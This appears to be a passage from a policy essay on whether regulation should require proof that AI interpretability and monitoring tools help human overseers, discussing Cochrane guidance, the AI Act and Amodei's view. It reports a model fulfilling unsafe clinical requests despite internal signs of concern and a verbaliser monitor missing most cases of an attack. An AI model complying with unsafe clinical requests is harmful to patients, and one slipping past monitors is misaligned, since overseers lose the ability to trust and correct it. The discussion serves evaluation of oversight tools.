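In March 2026, Cochrane published guidance that classifies uses of AI as acceptable, acceptable with human verification, or inappropriate, according to the trade publication Knowledgespeak. It has also chosen two tools from 48 submissions for a study of how AI can support reviews, though it says that taking part is not an endorsement.

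None of these rules sets a minimum for how many errors the human overseer must catch. Flemyng et al. report that a framework for guiding decisions about AI use is still being developed. Until such a framework exists, a reviewer who approves every summary in ten seconds arguably still technically meets a requirement for human oversight.

### Should rules demand proof that interpretability tools help?

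Article 14 of the AI Act mentions interpretation tools as one thing that may help overseers understand a system's output, but it doesn't require evidence that the tools help. Some researchers think such evidence should come first.

Proof is worth requiring because a readable signal can create false reassurance. Basu and colleagues could read triage hazards from a model's activations very accurately, but their attempts to correct its answers mostly failed or did harm. Hauke and colleagues gave 20 unsafe clinical requests to Gemma, which fulfilled six of them. The verbaliser's descriptions showed concern about safety in all six, but that concern did not stop the model from complying. Given these results, and the clinicians whom explanations failed to help, it is reasonable to ask a vendor for more than a high AUROC.

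Orgad and colleagues propose a similar standard for research, though not as a law. They want to judge interpretability work by the decisions and interventions it makes possible, and by whether it beats ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning. They cite a benchmark, AxBench, on which prompting and fine-tuning often outperformed interpretability methods at steering models. They also defend exploratory work that has no immediate use, so they would not apply the standard to everything.

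One argument against requiring interpretability by law is that it is too early. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2025 that the field was too immature for a mandate because it wasn't clear what a law should require companies to do. He preferred rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models. His company sells the models in question, so his view warrants some caution, but the verbaliser's uneven results support his point about maturity. A 2026 law requiring verbalisers would have mandated a tool that missed 43 of 50 cases of the most effective attack.

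A second objection is that strictly requiring a monitor to help correct errors would rule out useful tools. If a tool reliably flags altered summaries and a person then reads the original letter, the tool has served its purpose, even if no one can use the same signal to repair the model.

Amodei objects to forcing companies to use these tools, while the argument from failed corrections is mainly about companies that rely on them to show that a product is safe, so the two positions are closer than they look. A rule could leave the tools optional but require anyone who counts one as a safeguard to prove that it works. The proof should match the claim, so a vendor selling an alarm would have to show that it catches errors, and one selling a correction would have to show that it improves answers without introducing new mistakes.

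Testing the tool on summaries of evidence would be fairly cheap. The hospital could give two groups of reviewers the same summaries and sources, with known errors planted in some of the summaries, and also give one group the tool's output. If that group doesn't find more of the errors in the same time, the hospital is better off spending the money on reviewers.
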